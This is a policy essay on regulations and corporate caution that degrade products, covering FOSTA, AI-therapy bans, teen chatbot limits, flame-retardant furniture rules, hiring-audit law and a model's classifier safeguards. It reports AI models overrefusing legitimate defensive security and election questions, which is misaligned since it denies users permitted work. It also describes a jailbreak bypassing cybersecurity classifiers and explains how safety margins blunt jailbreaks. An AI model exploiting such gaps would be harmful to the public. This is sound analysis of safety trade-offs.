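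On April 6 the Department of Justice used older laws to seize Backpage, the largest site for advertising commercial sex. Zeng and colleagues studied the two closures together in 153 American cities. They compared cities that had many of these advertisements per resident with cities that had fewer, because any effect on crime should have been largest where the advertisements were most common. They found no effect on prostitution arrests, recorded sex trafficking cases, murders of women or reported rapes.

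The likely reason is that the trade moved. Within six months, advertisements and visits had almost returned to their earlier level, and about 75% of the increase at the remaining sites went to those outside US jurisdiction. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that police had more difficulty gathering tips and evidence because the market had scattered. Prosecutors had used FOSTA's new crime only once by March 2021, partly because older laws were working well enough. The GAO also warned that nobody can separate FOSTA's effect on the market from that of the Backpage seizure, because they came five days apart.

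Congress could have foreseen the move from what happened after Craigslist closed its "adult" section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. Buyers and sellers shifted to Backpage, which became the market leader.

Critics of FOSTA argue that it put sex workers in danger by taking away the sites they used to find and screen clients. The best support comes from the opposite case, in which Craigslist opened an erotic services section in one city after another. Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp (2024), in *Did Craigslist’s Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?*, estimate that the section reduced murders of women by 12% to 18% and reported rapes by 7% to 9%. They suggest this was because more sex workers met clients indoors and could screen them first. *Negotiated Safety?* also found an association between Backpage and fewer murders of women.

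Closing the sites may not have raised the murder rate by the same amount, because Craigslist was replacing the street in the early 2000s, whereas other websites replaced Craigslist in 2018. If most advertisers moved to those sites within months, they could have kept much of the protection, which would fit the lack of any change in Zeng and colleagues' figures, though some people probably did lose it. Reason's *Deplatforming Doesn't Make Sex Work Safer* cites a survey by COYOTE RI, a sex workers' rights group, in which 11% of participants with no earlier experience of street work turned to it after FOSTA (17% among trafficking survivors). A group campaigning against the law is likely to hear from the people it hurt most, so these percentages may be too high for sex workers in general, but such harm could easily fail to show up in citywide murder figures. A commentary from the think tank Brookings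 concludes that the law probably did increase the risk to sex workers.

There is also some evidence in FOSTA's favour. In a conference draft titled *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues examined prices on a site where clients review sex workers. After the law, prices for the youngest group rose by 7% to 17% relative to the others. The researchers infer from this that traffickers found it harder to sell minors, and they note that some of the remaining sites tightened their rules on underage advertisements. However, the review site doesn't let anyone list a person as under 18, so the youngest group consists of people whom clients described as 18 to 24, and their prices could have risen for reasons unrelated to minors.

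Craigslist's withdrawal looks like a clear case of compliance by degradation. It ended a service that many people used harmlessly, and the best study of the closures found no safety benefit. FOSTA as a whole is harder to judge, because a modest fall in child trafficking would matter a great deal but be very hard to detect.

### AI therapy after the Illinois ban

Illinois is one of seven states that had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). The others are Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Counts vary with the definition. A survey on an app vendor's website, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), lists six states with laws aimed at such products. It omits Colorado and Maine but includes Utah, which allows mental health chatbots and regulates their disclosures,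 advertising and use of personal data.

Ash's exit from Illinois passes the main attribution test because the app blocked people there shortly after the state passed its law. But the company had some choice. In its first notice, it told users that Illinois was still working out its policy and that "we've decided not to operate" there in the meantime (quoted in Rinehart (2025), *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*). The company later changed the message to blame the legislation and urge users to email their legislators. A firm's explanation to its customers can change with its political strategy, so an inspector should keep the early versions.

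The law's wording gave Ash a reason to be careful. Rinehart notes that the law covers services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health. The word "improve" could cover almost any app that helps people feel better, including a meditation or diary app. Ash was especially exposed because it advertised itself as therapy.

No one appears to have published data on where Ash's users in Illinois went, but alternatives are easy to find. *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice, California lawmakers try to set some limits* (Ibarra, 2026) describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in empathy and active listening, with a disclaimer in smaller type that users should treat everything it says as fiction. Ibarra reports that, by some estimates, one in eight teenagers and young adults turns to chatbots for help with mental health.

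Seven states have adopted similar bans at different times, so researchers could estimate the effects by comparing each state with those that had not yet acted, much as Cunningham and colleagues did with the arrival of Craigslist. Useful measures would include calls to crisis lines, first appointments with therapists and visits to general chatbots. If visits to general chatbots rose after a ban but appointments didn't, the ban would mainly have moved people to products not designed for therapy.

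A serious argument for the bans is that safe therapy chatbots may not yet exist. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Shastri that chatbots grounded in science, built with experts and monitored by humans could help people before they reach a crisis, but that none were currently on the market. Earkick's chief executive said that her app was never meant to prevent suicide and would not alert the police if a user talked about self-harm. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws, rejected the idea that a shortage of therapists justifies giving a bot to someone with a serious illness. If the apps on sale are unsafe for people in crisis, a state can reasonably remove them, even though some mildly anxious users will lose a tool they liked.

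This argument justifies a ban only while it remains true, and Illinois has no procedure for checking whether it does. It also applies at least as strongly to general chatbots, which the ban does not cover. When he signed the law, the governor gave a second argument, that it would protect the jobs of the state's qualified mental health workers. A ban can protect jobs by removing a good app as well as a bad one, so anyone evaluating the law has to separate the two aims before counting Ash's departure as a success.

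### Teenagers and companion chatbots

Lawsuits changed teenagers' access to chatbots before most of the new state laws did. The best-known case involved Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of such conversations, and his mother sued the company in October 2024. Other families later sued too. On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 and limit it to two hours a day until then. They could still use its characters to make videos and stories.

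No law in force required this. California's SB 243, which the governor had signed that month, demanded reminders and a crisis protocol, and a company could provide both while still letting teenagers chat. But the company had many other reasons to act. In September the FTC had opened inquiries into seven chatbot companies, including Character.AI, over possible harm to children and teenagers, as Shastri reported. The day before the announcement, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. These events were so close together that the dates don't establish which one mattered most, though liability and the prospect of a ban are much more plausible causes than the duties in SB 243.

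The withdrawal was also fairly cheap. Character.AI said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, and teenagers usually bring in less money than adults. A company in that position would avoid a lot of legal risk for a small loss of sales, so it is hard to tell whether conscience or money drove the decision.

Character.AI's stated reason for ending open-ended chat with teenagers was concern about how it might affect them even when content filters work perfectly. If the danger is that a lonely fourteen-year-old comes to depend on a character, filtering out dangerous sentences will not remove it. Ending the conversations would then reduce the hazard directly, and would no more be degradation than taking a toy with small parts off the shelves for toddlers. However, this theory of harm is plausible but unproven, and teenagers can easily switch to other chatbots. In a Pew Research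 Center survey of American teenagers conducted shortly before the announcement, 9% said they used Character.AI and 59% said they used ChatGPT.

Meta took a narrower approach at first. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Later that month the company said it would train the chatbots not to talk to teenagers about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or romance, and would limit which characters teenagers could use. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready, but would keep its general assistant available to them.

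Bad publicity was probably the immediate cause here, because Meta announced its changes within weeks of the Reuters story. Stopping a chatbot from flirting with a thirteen-year-old removes something harmful and takes nothing of value from the child. It is much riskier to stop the chatbot from talking about self-harm, since a teenager who raises the subject may not have told anyone else. Meta said its chatbots would direct teenagers to expert help instead, so the value of that change depends on how many follow the advice.

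OpenAI had a harder problem, because hundreds of millions of adults used the same product as teenagers. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after confiding in ChatGPT, sued the company. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, was more open about lost legitimate use than executives usually are. He wrote that the restrictions OpenAI had placed on ChatGPT out of caution about mental health had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. He promised to relax the restrictions now that the company had better tools.

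The main new tool was *age prediction*, which OpenAI began to introduce widely in January 2026. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age and the times of day when it is active. If so, ChatGPT applies stricter rules on subjects such as graphic violence and sexual role play. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT treats the user as a minor, and misclassified adults can prove their age with a selfie. This is a real attempt to improve the trade-off, since it aims the restrictions at the people they are meant to protect. But some adults now have to hand over a photograph to get back what they had before, and some teenagers will pass as adults.

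OpenAI also had a commercial reason to build the age-prediction system. In the same message, Altman had promised that verified adults would be able to generate erotica, a feature the company later postponed. OpenAI could hardly have sold that feature without a way to keep children out. It might therefore have built the system without any lawsuit, though the commercial motive doesn't make age prediction a worse safety measure.

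The three firms were under similar pressure but responded quite differently, so neither the lawsuits nor the FTC's inquiry determined how they responded. The number of users each firm stood to lose probably mattered more. Schoolchildren use ChatGPT for homework, and OpenAI would have lost far more users by shutting them out than Character.AI did. Drafters can expect the same rule to make a specialised companion app stop serving minors and a general chatbot add an age filter.

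None of this shows whether teenagers are safer. A drop in the time they spend with companion characters would be good news if they spent that time with friends or asleep, but not if they recreated the same characters in a general chatbot. Legislators have proposed laws without waiting for this evidence, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots that year. New York's ban on certain features for minors, which takes effect in January 2027, will be a better test than the voluntary changes because researchers will be able to compare teenagers there with teenagers in states without one.

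### Gemini and elections

An observer can easily credit a rule with a restriction that a company had already planned, as with Google's chatbot Gemini. In February 2024 an Indian user asked Gemini whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. It replied that some experts had described his policies that way, and a government minister publicly accused Google of breaking Indian law. On March 1 the government advised companies to get its permission before releasing "unreliable" AI models in India, and warned them not to threaten the integrity of elections. On March 12 Google announced that Gemini would no longer answer many questions about India's coming general election and would tell users to try Google Search instead.

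India's advice can't fully explain Google's restriction on election questions, although the sequence of events makes it look as if the company gave in to the government. Google had said in December 2023, more than two months before the row, that it would restrict such questions ahead of the US presidential vote. India dropped the permission requirement, the harshest part of its advice, on March 15, three days after Google's announcement, but Google kept the restriction. The advice may have affected how early or how broadly Google applied the policy in India.

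When the news site TechCrunch tested several chatbots in March 2025, Gemini still declined many political questions, while ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI answered them. Google's rivals operated in many of the same countries, so Google's own caution seems to explain Gemini's refusals better than any law that applied to the industry. Google had particular reason to be cautious because it had apologised in February 2024 for historically inaccurate pictures of people that Gemini had generated.

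The original restriction was defensible. A voter who gets the wrong polling date may lose their vote, and a later correction can't restore it. Chatbots were also bad at answering voters' questions at the time. In early 2024, the AI Democracy Projects asked election officials and other experts to rate answers from five leading models, and the raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Using a search engine instead took people a few seconds and probably gave them better information, so the restriction may well have made Gemini safer for questions about how and where to vote.

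The case for the block was much weaker a year later, after the American and Indian elections. In TechCrunch's tests, Gemini at one point declined to name the current US president and vice president, which did nothing to protect voters. Google fixed that error after the journalists asked about it. A company loses little by leaving a broad block in place, and if no law required the block, no repeal or expiry date will prompt anyone to remove it.

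## Tests and approvals that count only harmful output

A regulator can avoid some of the weaknesses of notices and lawsuits by requiring a product to pass a test or win official approval before it is sold. But officials then judge the product only on what they measure. A *one-sided test* counts only harmful output, such as a sofa that catches fire or a chatbot answer that helps an attacker. A firm can pass such a test by making the product worse in ways nobody measures, which is often cheaper than making it safer.

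### California's furniture test

In 1972 California passed a law requiring upholstered furniture sold in the state to be fire retardant, and left a state bureau to define the term. From 1975 the bureau's standard, Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117), required the foam inside cushions to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds. Technicians tested the foam without its fabric cover.

Manufacturers could pass the test in any way they liked, and most treated the foam with flame-retardant chemicals. For about three decades they mainly used pentaBDE. It made up about 3% to 5% of the weight of treated foam and escaped easily into household dust (Zota, Rudel and colleagues, 2008, *Elevated House Dust and Serum Concentrations of PBDEs in California*). No other state had such a rule, but manufacturers sold the same furniture across the country to simplify production (Volz, 2025, *A Proposal to Permanently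 Ban Flame Retardant Chemicals*).

The treated foam passed the test but did little to stop fires. In a real fire the fabric ignites first and exposes the foam to a much larger flame than the test does. When the state proposed a new standard in 2013, the California Department of Consumer Affairs' *Initial Statement of Reasons* cited a federal study that found no significant difference between foam made to pass TB 117 and untreated foam. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had reached a similar conclusion, and had also found that lightly treated foam increased the damage a smouldering cigarette did to the fabric above it. Furniture fires killed an estimated 50 Californians a year, and 44 of those deaths were smoking-related, so the chemicals may have slightly worsened the main hazard.

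In *Flame Retardants in Furniture*, Blum and Babrauskas found that furniture with compliant foam and furniture without it showed no measurable difference in how fast they gave off heat at their peak, or in how long they took to reach that peak, which is a rough measure of the time people have to escape. They add that fire deaths fell no faster in California than in states without a furniture standard, but that comparison is weak because people in those states were buying much of the same furniture. Blum's institute campaigns against flame retardants, but federal tests support the same conclusion. Volz notes that when the CPSC burned full-size chairs, treated foam did not significantly slow the flames, whereas a fire-resistant barrier between the fabric and the foam did. If California had tested whole chairs, manufacturers would have had a reason to use barriers.

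TB 117 also took no account of the chemicals' effects on people. Zota and colleagues vacuumed dust from 49 homes in two Northern Californian communities and found levels of three pentaBDE components 4 to 10 times higher than researchers had reported elsewhere in North America. The levels were about 200 times those in Germany and the UK. In a national health survey, Californians had nearly twice as much of these chemicals in their blood as other Americans, after adjustments for age, sex, income and country of birth. The Californians surveyed came from only four counties, and Zota's team called for a larger sample. Animal studies had linked the chemicals to thyroid problems and impaired brain development, and later research associated them with lower IQ in people.

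US manufacturers stopped producing the flame retardant pentaBDE in 2004, but furniture foam still had to pass a flame test. Furniture makers therefore switched to organophosphate flame retardants, some of which also raise health concerns. Manufacturers covered by Proposition 65 similarly replaced one plastic softener with another.

### What changed in 2013

The revised standard, TB 117-2013, replaced the open-flame test with one in which technicians put a lit cigarette on a small mock-up of a seat, made from the material being tested and standard materials. Most fabrics and foams can pass without added chemicals. The change also cost the industry little, since the state estimated that 80% to 85% of US manufacturers already met the voluntary standard it had based the new test on.

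The revision allowed manufacturers to leave the chemicals out but didn't require them to. A separate California law has limited flame retardants in furniture to 1,000 parts per million since 2020. The cigarette test also became the national standard in 2021, by order of Congress (CPSC, *Standard for the Flammability of Upholstered Furniture*, 2021).

Exposure has fallen in homes that replaced their old furniture. Rodgers, Bennett and colleagues (2021), in *Do flame retardant concentrations change in dust*, followed 42 participants in Northern California who replaced their old couches or just the foam inside them. Dust levels of all seven flame retardants the team tracked fell in nearly every home. The Silent Spring Institute's *Toxic flame retardants in people's bodies drop after replacing old furniture* (2025) reports on a later study, in which levels of pentaBDE and its relatives in people's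 bodies halved in just over a year, and fell two to four times faster than in participants who kept their couches. Replacing furniture did not significantly change levels of organophosphate flame retardants, according to Biomonitoring California's *Does your furniture contain harmful chemicals?* (2025), which suggests that people may also be absorbing them from cars and electronics.

The Vinyl Institute's *How is California lowering furniture fire safety* criticizes the revised test because the state gave up testing against open flames. Candles and lighters still start fatal fires, and according to the CPSC, national deaths from furniture fires with small open flames have stayed fairly constant since 1980. But the objection assumes that the old test protected people from those fires, and the burn tests suggest that it didn't. *The Feasibility, Benefits and Costs of Adopting TB 117-2013* (2016),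 by CPSC staff, makes a better-founded criticism. It found that the cigarette test's results were not consistent enough.

From January 2027 California will ban fibreglass in furniture fire barriers because people might inhale the fragments. Volz warns that manufacturers who relied on those barriers may then go back to flame retardants, at levels below the legal limit. A drafter who changes one rule about a product should therefore recheck which way of meeting the others is cheapest.

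### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Officials who judge an AI model only by its harmful answers can miss the harm its refusals cause, just as California's furniture regulators missed the dust. The US government's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 is an unusually well-documented example, though most of the documents come from Anthropic, which had an interest in how the events were portrayed.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers covering four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, some work on building advanced AI models, and *distillation* (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a request in Anthropic's own apps triggered a classifier, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled it instead.

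Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, and it calls this a *safety margin*. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, which corresponds to a strict threshold on the trade-off curve.

The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for danger, real harm starts at 70, and a jailbreak lowers any request's score by 10 points. If the classifier blocks everything from 65 upwards, the jailbreak gets a harmful request with a true score of 72 through. If it blocks from 40 upwards, the jailbreak helps only requests with true scores below 50, which are harmless. However, the product then no longer answers harmless requests with scores between 40 and 64.

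Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it blocked almost everything in biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, explains why. Without safeguards, the model fell short of the company's threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, but this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts. The report also acknowledges that the company prioritised its classifiers' coverage over their precision so that it could launch sooner.

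The safeguards did well in early tests. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reports that the model complied with none of the harmful cybersecurity requests one outside partner sent it, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. People seeking rewards spent over 1,000 hours without finding a *universal jailbreak*, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, made some progress towards one in a short period of testing.

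According to the same announcement, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) likewise reports that at least 95% of sessions run entirely on Fable 5. Both figures are shares of sessions, which can each contain many requests, so neither measures the share of traffic or users that the safeguards affected.

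The average also hides how unevenly the blocks are distributed. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 sessions are about biology, and that all 30 fall back, along with 15 of the other 970. The overall rate is only 4.5%, even though biologists can't use the model for any of their biology sessions.

### The June suspension

On June 12, three days after the launch, the government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

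Anthropic tested the reported technique over the next two weeks. It found that many weaker models could do the same work, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could match Fable 5 on the most worrying part of the report. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to work within the safety margin, and that this work was routine defensive security.

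Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report, which it did in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not publish how much more often. Outsiders therefore can't work out whether blocking the reported behaviour was worth the added disruption to programmers.

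The safety benefit was probably small if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic's apps send blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that could do the same work. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and might refuse, but an attacker could also use one of the other models.

The government has a reasonable defence. Officials had just learned of a gap in a powerful new model and couldn't yet know whether it was an isolated flaw or the first of many. Anthropic's reassuring results came later. The argument that weaker models can do the same thing also has a limit, because every developer could use it to avoid fixing its own model. However, researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is harder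 to see what the extra blocking achieved.

Anthropic has since proposed a way to score jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could discover it

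The June technique would score low on the first of these. A company whose product the government has just suspended has an obvious interest in such a standard, but the standard would still improve on treating every bypass alike, because it measures how much harm each one makes possible. It does not measure how many harmless requests the fix would block, so an official could use it and still approve an unnecessarily broad classifier.

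### The August revision

On August 7, Anthropic announced the narrower biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Users could get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and doctors could use it for more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, which by then was the newer Opus 5.

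The size of the drop gives some idea of how broad the original block was. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and those with both legitimate and dangerous uses. If so, the company had no lasting reason to divert most of the biology requests it had been diverting since June. But it published the gain in usefulness without giving a catch rate or saying how many more dangerous requests now get through, and an inspector needs that information too.

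### Did the government cause the extra blocking?

The Fable 5 case can be read as showing that an authority rewards wider blocking when it looks only at the harmful output that got through. The government issued its order after it learned of a bypass, and lifted the order once Anthropic had blocked the behaviour. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that officials limited how many harmless requests could be blocked. The company couldn't sell its best model while the order lasted, so it had a strong reason to accept a broader classifier at once instead of spending more weeks on a precise one.

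The wide margin can also be read as sound caution. Anthropic chose it before any order, told users about it at launch and narrowed it in biology within two months. Fortune quotes a company executive saying at launch that some harmless requests might "end up being blocked initially". Misuse of biology could be catastrophic and irreversible, while a student who gets an answer from Opus loses fairly little. When a firm doesn't yet know how dangerous its model is, it makes sense to start strict and relax later.

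The dates mostly settle which reading fits which restriction. The second reading is much stronger for the biology block, because Anthropic imposed it three days before the government order. The first is much stronger for the extra flags on coding, which the order explains, since Anthropic added them to deal with the reported bypass.

Later events offer some further support for the first reading. In a help page describing the position in September, Anthropic lists biology, distillation and AI development as the areas where its false positive rates are lowest. That leaves cybersecurity, the subject of the government's order, as the least precise. A company that has lost its product for 19 days over one miss may well be slower to relax the classifier concerned. But cybersecurity may simply be harder to classify, since attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing.

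By late 2026 the safeguards had changed but were still in place. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that the company's newest model still sends many cybersecurity and biology requests to less capable models, and that affected teams can apply for adjusted safeguards.

### What refusals cost defenders

The best measurements of how refusals affect security work come from older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every request came from a defender with permission to do the work, so every refusal was a false positive.

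Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The average again hides large differences, this time between tasks:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an attack | 18.9% |
| Reading activity logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the others. But Campbell and colleagues found that such words alone didn't explain the refusals. They trained simple programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. A program that checked only for attack-related words and claims of permission did little better than chance, while one that used the meaning of the whole request did well. The models seem to have learned to refuse requests that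 resemble attacks, including much defensive work.

Telling the model about the competition or the user's defensive role made refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that claimed permission in this way and 11.6% of those that didn't. People may have mentioned permission mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would explain part of the gap. To check, Campbell's team rewrote the refused requests without the claim, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. It is reasonable for a model to give such claims little weight, since an attacker can type the same words. But treating an honest explanation as suspicious penalises the defenders who are most open about what they are doing.

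Campbell and colleagues' refusal figures include vague, generic answers as well as outright refusals. They sent no requests from attackers, so their study can't show whether the stricter models stopped more attacks. A regulator who looked only at these results would overlook harmful output, just as one who looked only at jailbreaks would overlook refusals of legitimate requests. No law or official test required the 2024 models to refuse, so the results show the effect of developers' own training, not of regulation.

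The results help a drafter predict that a one-sided test would hurt defenders more than attackers. Defenders in a real attack have little time to rephrase a question. An automated defence system may not be able to rephrase at all, and could leave a computer exposed after a refusal. Attackers can choose a model with few safeguards or retrain one to stop refusing. A rule that makes compliant models refuse more could therefore leave defenders with worse tools while attackers keep the ones they have.

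Nobody outside Anthropic can yet say how much false positives hurt users of Fable 5. On its help page, Anthropic warns people who use the model for routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates, but it gives no number. If Opus is good enough for the task, a false positive that falls back to it should hurt the user less than a refusal from one of the 2024 models.

### What scientists lose

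Anthropic's launch announcement gives a rough measure of the gap, for biologists, between the blocked model and its replacement. In blind comparisons, the company's own scientists preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses in molecular biology to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster for its experts. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so a researcher whose request falls back to Opus loses something like this advantage. Anthropic may have overstated the new model's abilities, but it had no reason to exaggerate how much its safeguards take away from users.

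False positives can also cost users money, though this is a smaller harm. To make it harder to attack its safeguards in bulk, Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology, distillation and AI development classifiers block before the model has written anything. A scientist can therefore pay for a request that was wrongly blocked, and then pay again for the Opus answer. The charge may deter some attackers, but it also slightly reduces what Anthropic loses by blocking too much.

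In many of these blocks, the classifier may be working as intended. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The models did better than specialised tools, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so a classifier may be meant to block such requests even when they come from a gene therapist. A more precise filter can't fully solve this problem, because it would need to know who the user is, and the text of the request doesn't establish that. Weidener and colleagues' protein-design tests found high refusal rates even for ordinary human proteins, which is a different problem that better filters can fix.

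### Removing dangerous knowledge from training

A developer can also give up a dangerous ability earlier, by removing material about cyberattacks from a model's training data. Suppose this lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 80% to 70%, and the developer's previous model scored 40%.

This sacrifice can look large or small, depending on the comparison. The model fails 30% of the test instead of 20%, an increase of half, but the company still releases a model that is far better at hacking than the previous one. The first comparison might satisfy an official who asked only whether the company had reduced the danger, but someone worried about what new things attackers could do would care more about the second.

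Removing the material makes most sense for a company that publishes its model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone with enough computing power can then run the model without the developer's filters. Missing knowledge is harder to get round than a filter, although a skilled attacker could train the model further on the missing material.

Removing this knowledge from a model also takes it away from defenders. Anthropic can switch a classifier off for a hospital's security team and leave it on for everyone else, and it narrowed its biology classifier without retraining Fable 5. A company that had removed the knowledge would have to retrain its model to restore it. Users may also find the loss harder to notice, because the model would give weaker answers with no warning that anything is missing. A score on a hacking test can't measure this loss. A regulator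 would need the model's results on defensive work from before and after the filtering, especially on the hardening and malware analysis that Campbell and colleagues found models refusing most.

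## Duties to document and report

A duty to write a safety plan or report an accident seldom makes a product worse, because the inspector checks a file and a firm can complete that file without blocking any requests. For the same reason, the duty may not make the product safer, so a drafter who chooses it to avoid degradation may get only paper compliance.

Documentation can still change a firm's conduct if the firm would rather fix a problem than disclose it publicly, as Proposition 65's warnings showed. This works only if the firm has to disclose the problem, and New York City's law on hiring software made it easy for firms to avoid disclosure.

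### New York City's law on hiring software

Many employers use software to rank job applicants. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes one tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use such tools to have an independent auditor check them for race and gender bias every year. Employers must also post the results and tell applicants about the tool.

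The audit's main figure is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women to the next round, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it lets an employer keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.7 as long as the employer publishes the figure.

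For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report.

The other 253 did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight is exempt, even if a competitor using identical software is not. Outsiders can't see how an employer weighs a score, so when they find no audit, they can't tell whether the employer broke the law, decided it was exempt, or has no such tool. The study calls this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey,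 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Publishing could be expensive, because a bad ratio is useful evidence for anyone suing the employer for discrimination. Suppose an audit costs $30,000, comes out badly, and creates a 5% chance of a $2 million claim once it is public. Auditing and publishing would then cost $130,000 on average. The study puts the maximum fine for not publishing at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. An employer with a 1% chance of paying the full year's fine expects to lose about $5,500, far less than the cost of publishing.

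The audits that employers did publish look too good to be typical. Only nine of the 386 ratios in them were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that level. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. The employers in the sample may have used unusually fair tools, but selective publication is a more likely explanation.

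*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that employers could also leave data from particular periods out of an audit if they disclosed the omission. The city's rules let auditors omit any group that made up less than 2% of the data, and a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason.

At least one employer told the researchers that, to comply, it had stopped using hiring software for jobs in New York City but still used it elsewhere. Applicants benefited only if the employer's recruiters were fairer than the software, and no law requires employers to publish their recruiters' impact ratios.

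*Null Compliance* covers only the law's first months and mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers emailed to applicants. But a later audit by the New York State Comptroller found that official enforcement was weak too. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same group. The auditors also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's helpline never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

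The agency's review covered 32 companies, all of which had published an audit, so it left out employers that had not. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including closer checks on published audits, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Applicants who receive no notice have little reason to complain. The reforms may therefore give employers more reason not to publish an audit, since those that do will now face closer scrutiny than those that don't.

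### Laws on the most advanced models

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act place similar duties on the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. All three require companies to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. The two state laws also require them to follow a safety plan. The EU Act requires testing but no plan as such, though a voluntary code of practice recommends a "Safety and Security Framework" for the testing and risk assessment. A company that follows the code can use it as evidence that it complies with the Act.

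The table shows how the three laws compared in January 2026, according to Miller and colleagues.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million to $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Audit | Not required | Internal review | Internal, details undecided |
| Harm that makes an incident reportable | 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | A death, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to property |
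| Deadline for reporting | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |

The two American laws also cover some events short of disaster. In California, for example, developers must report cases where their model deceives them in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

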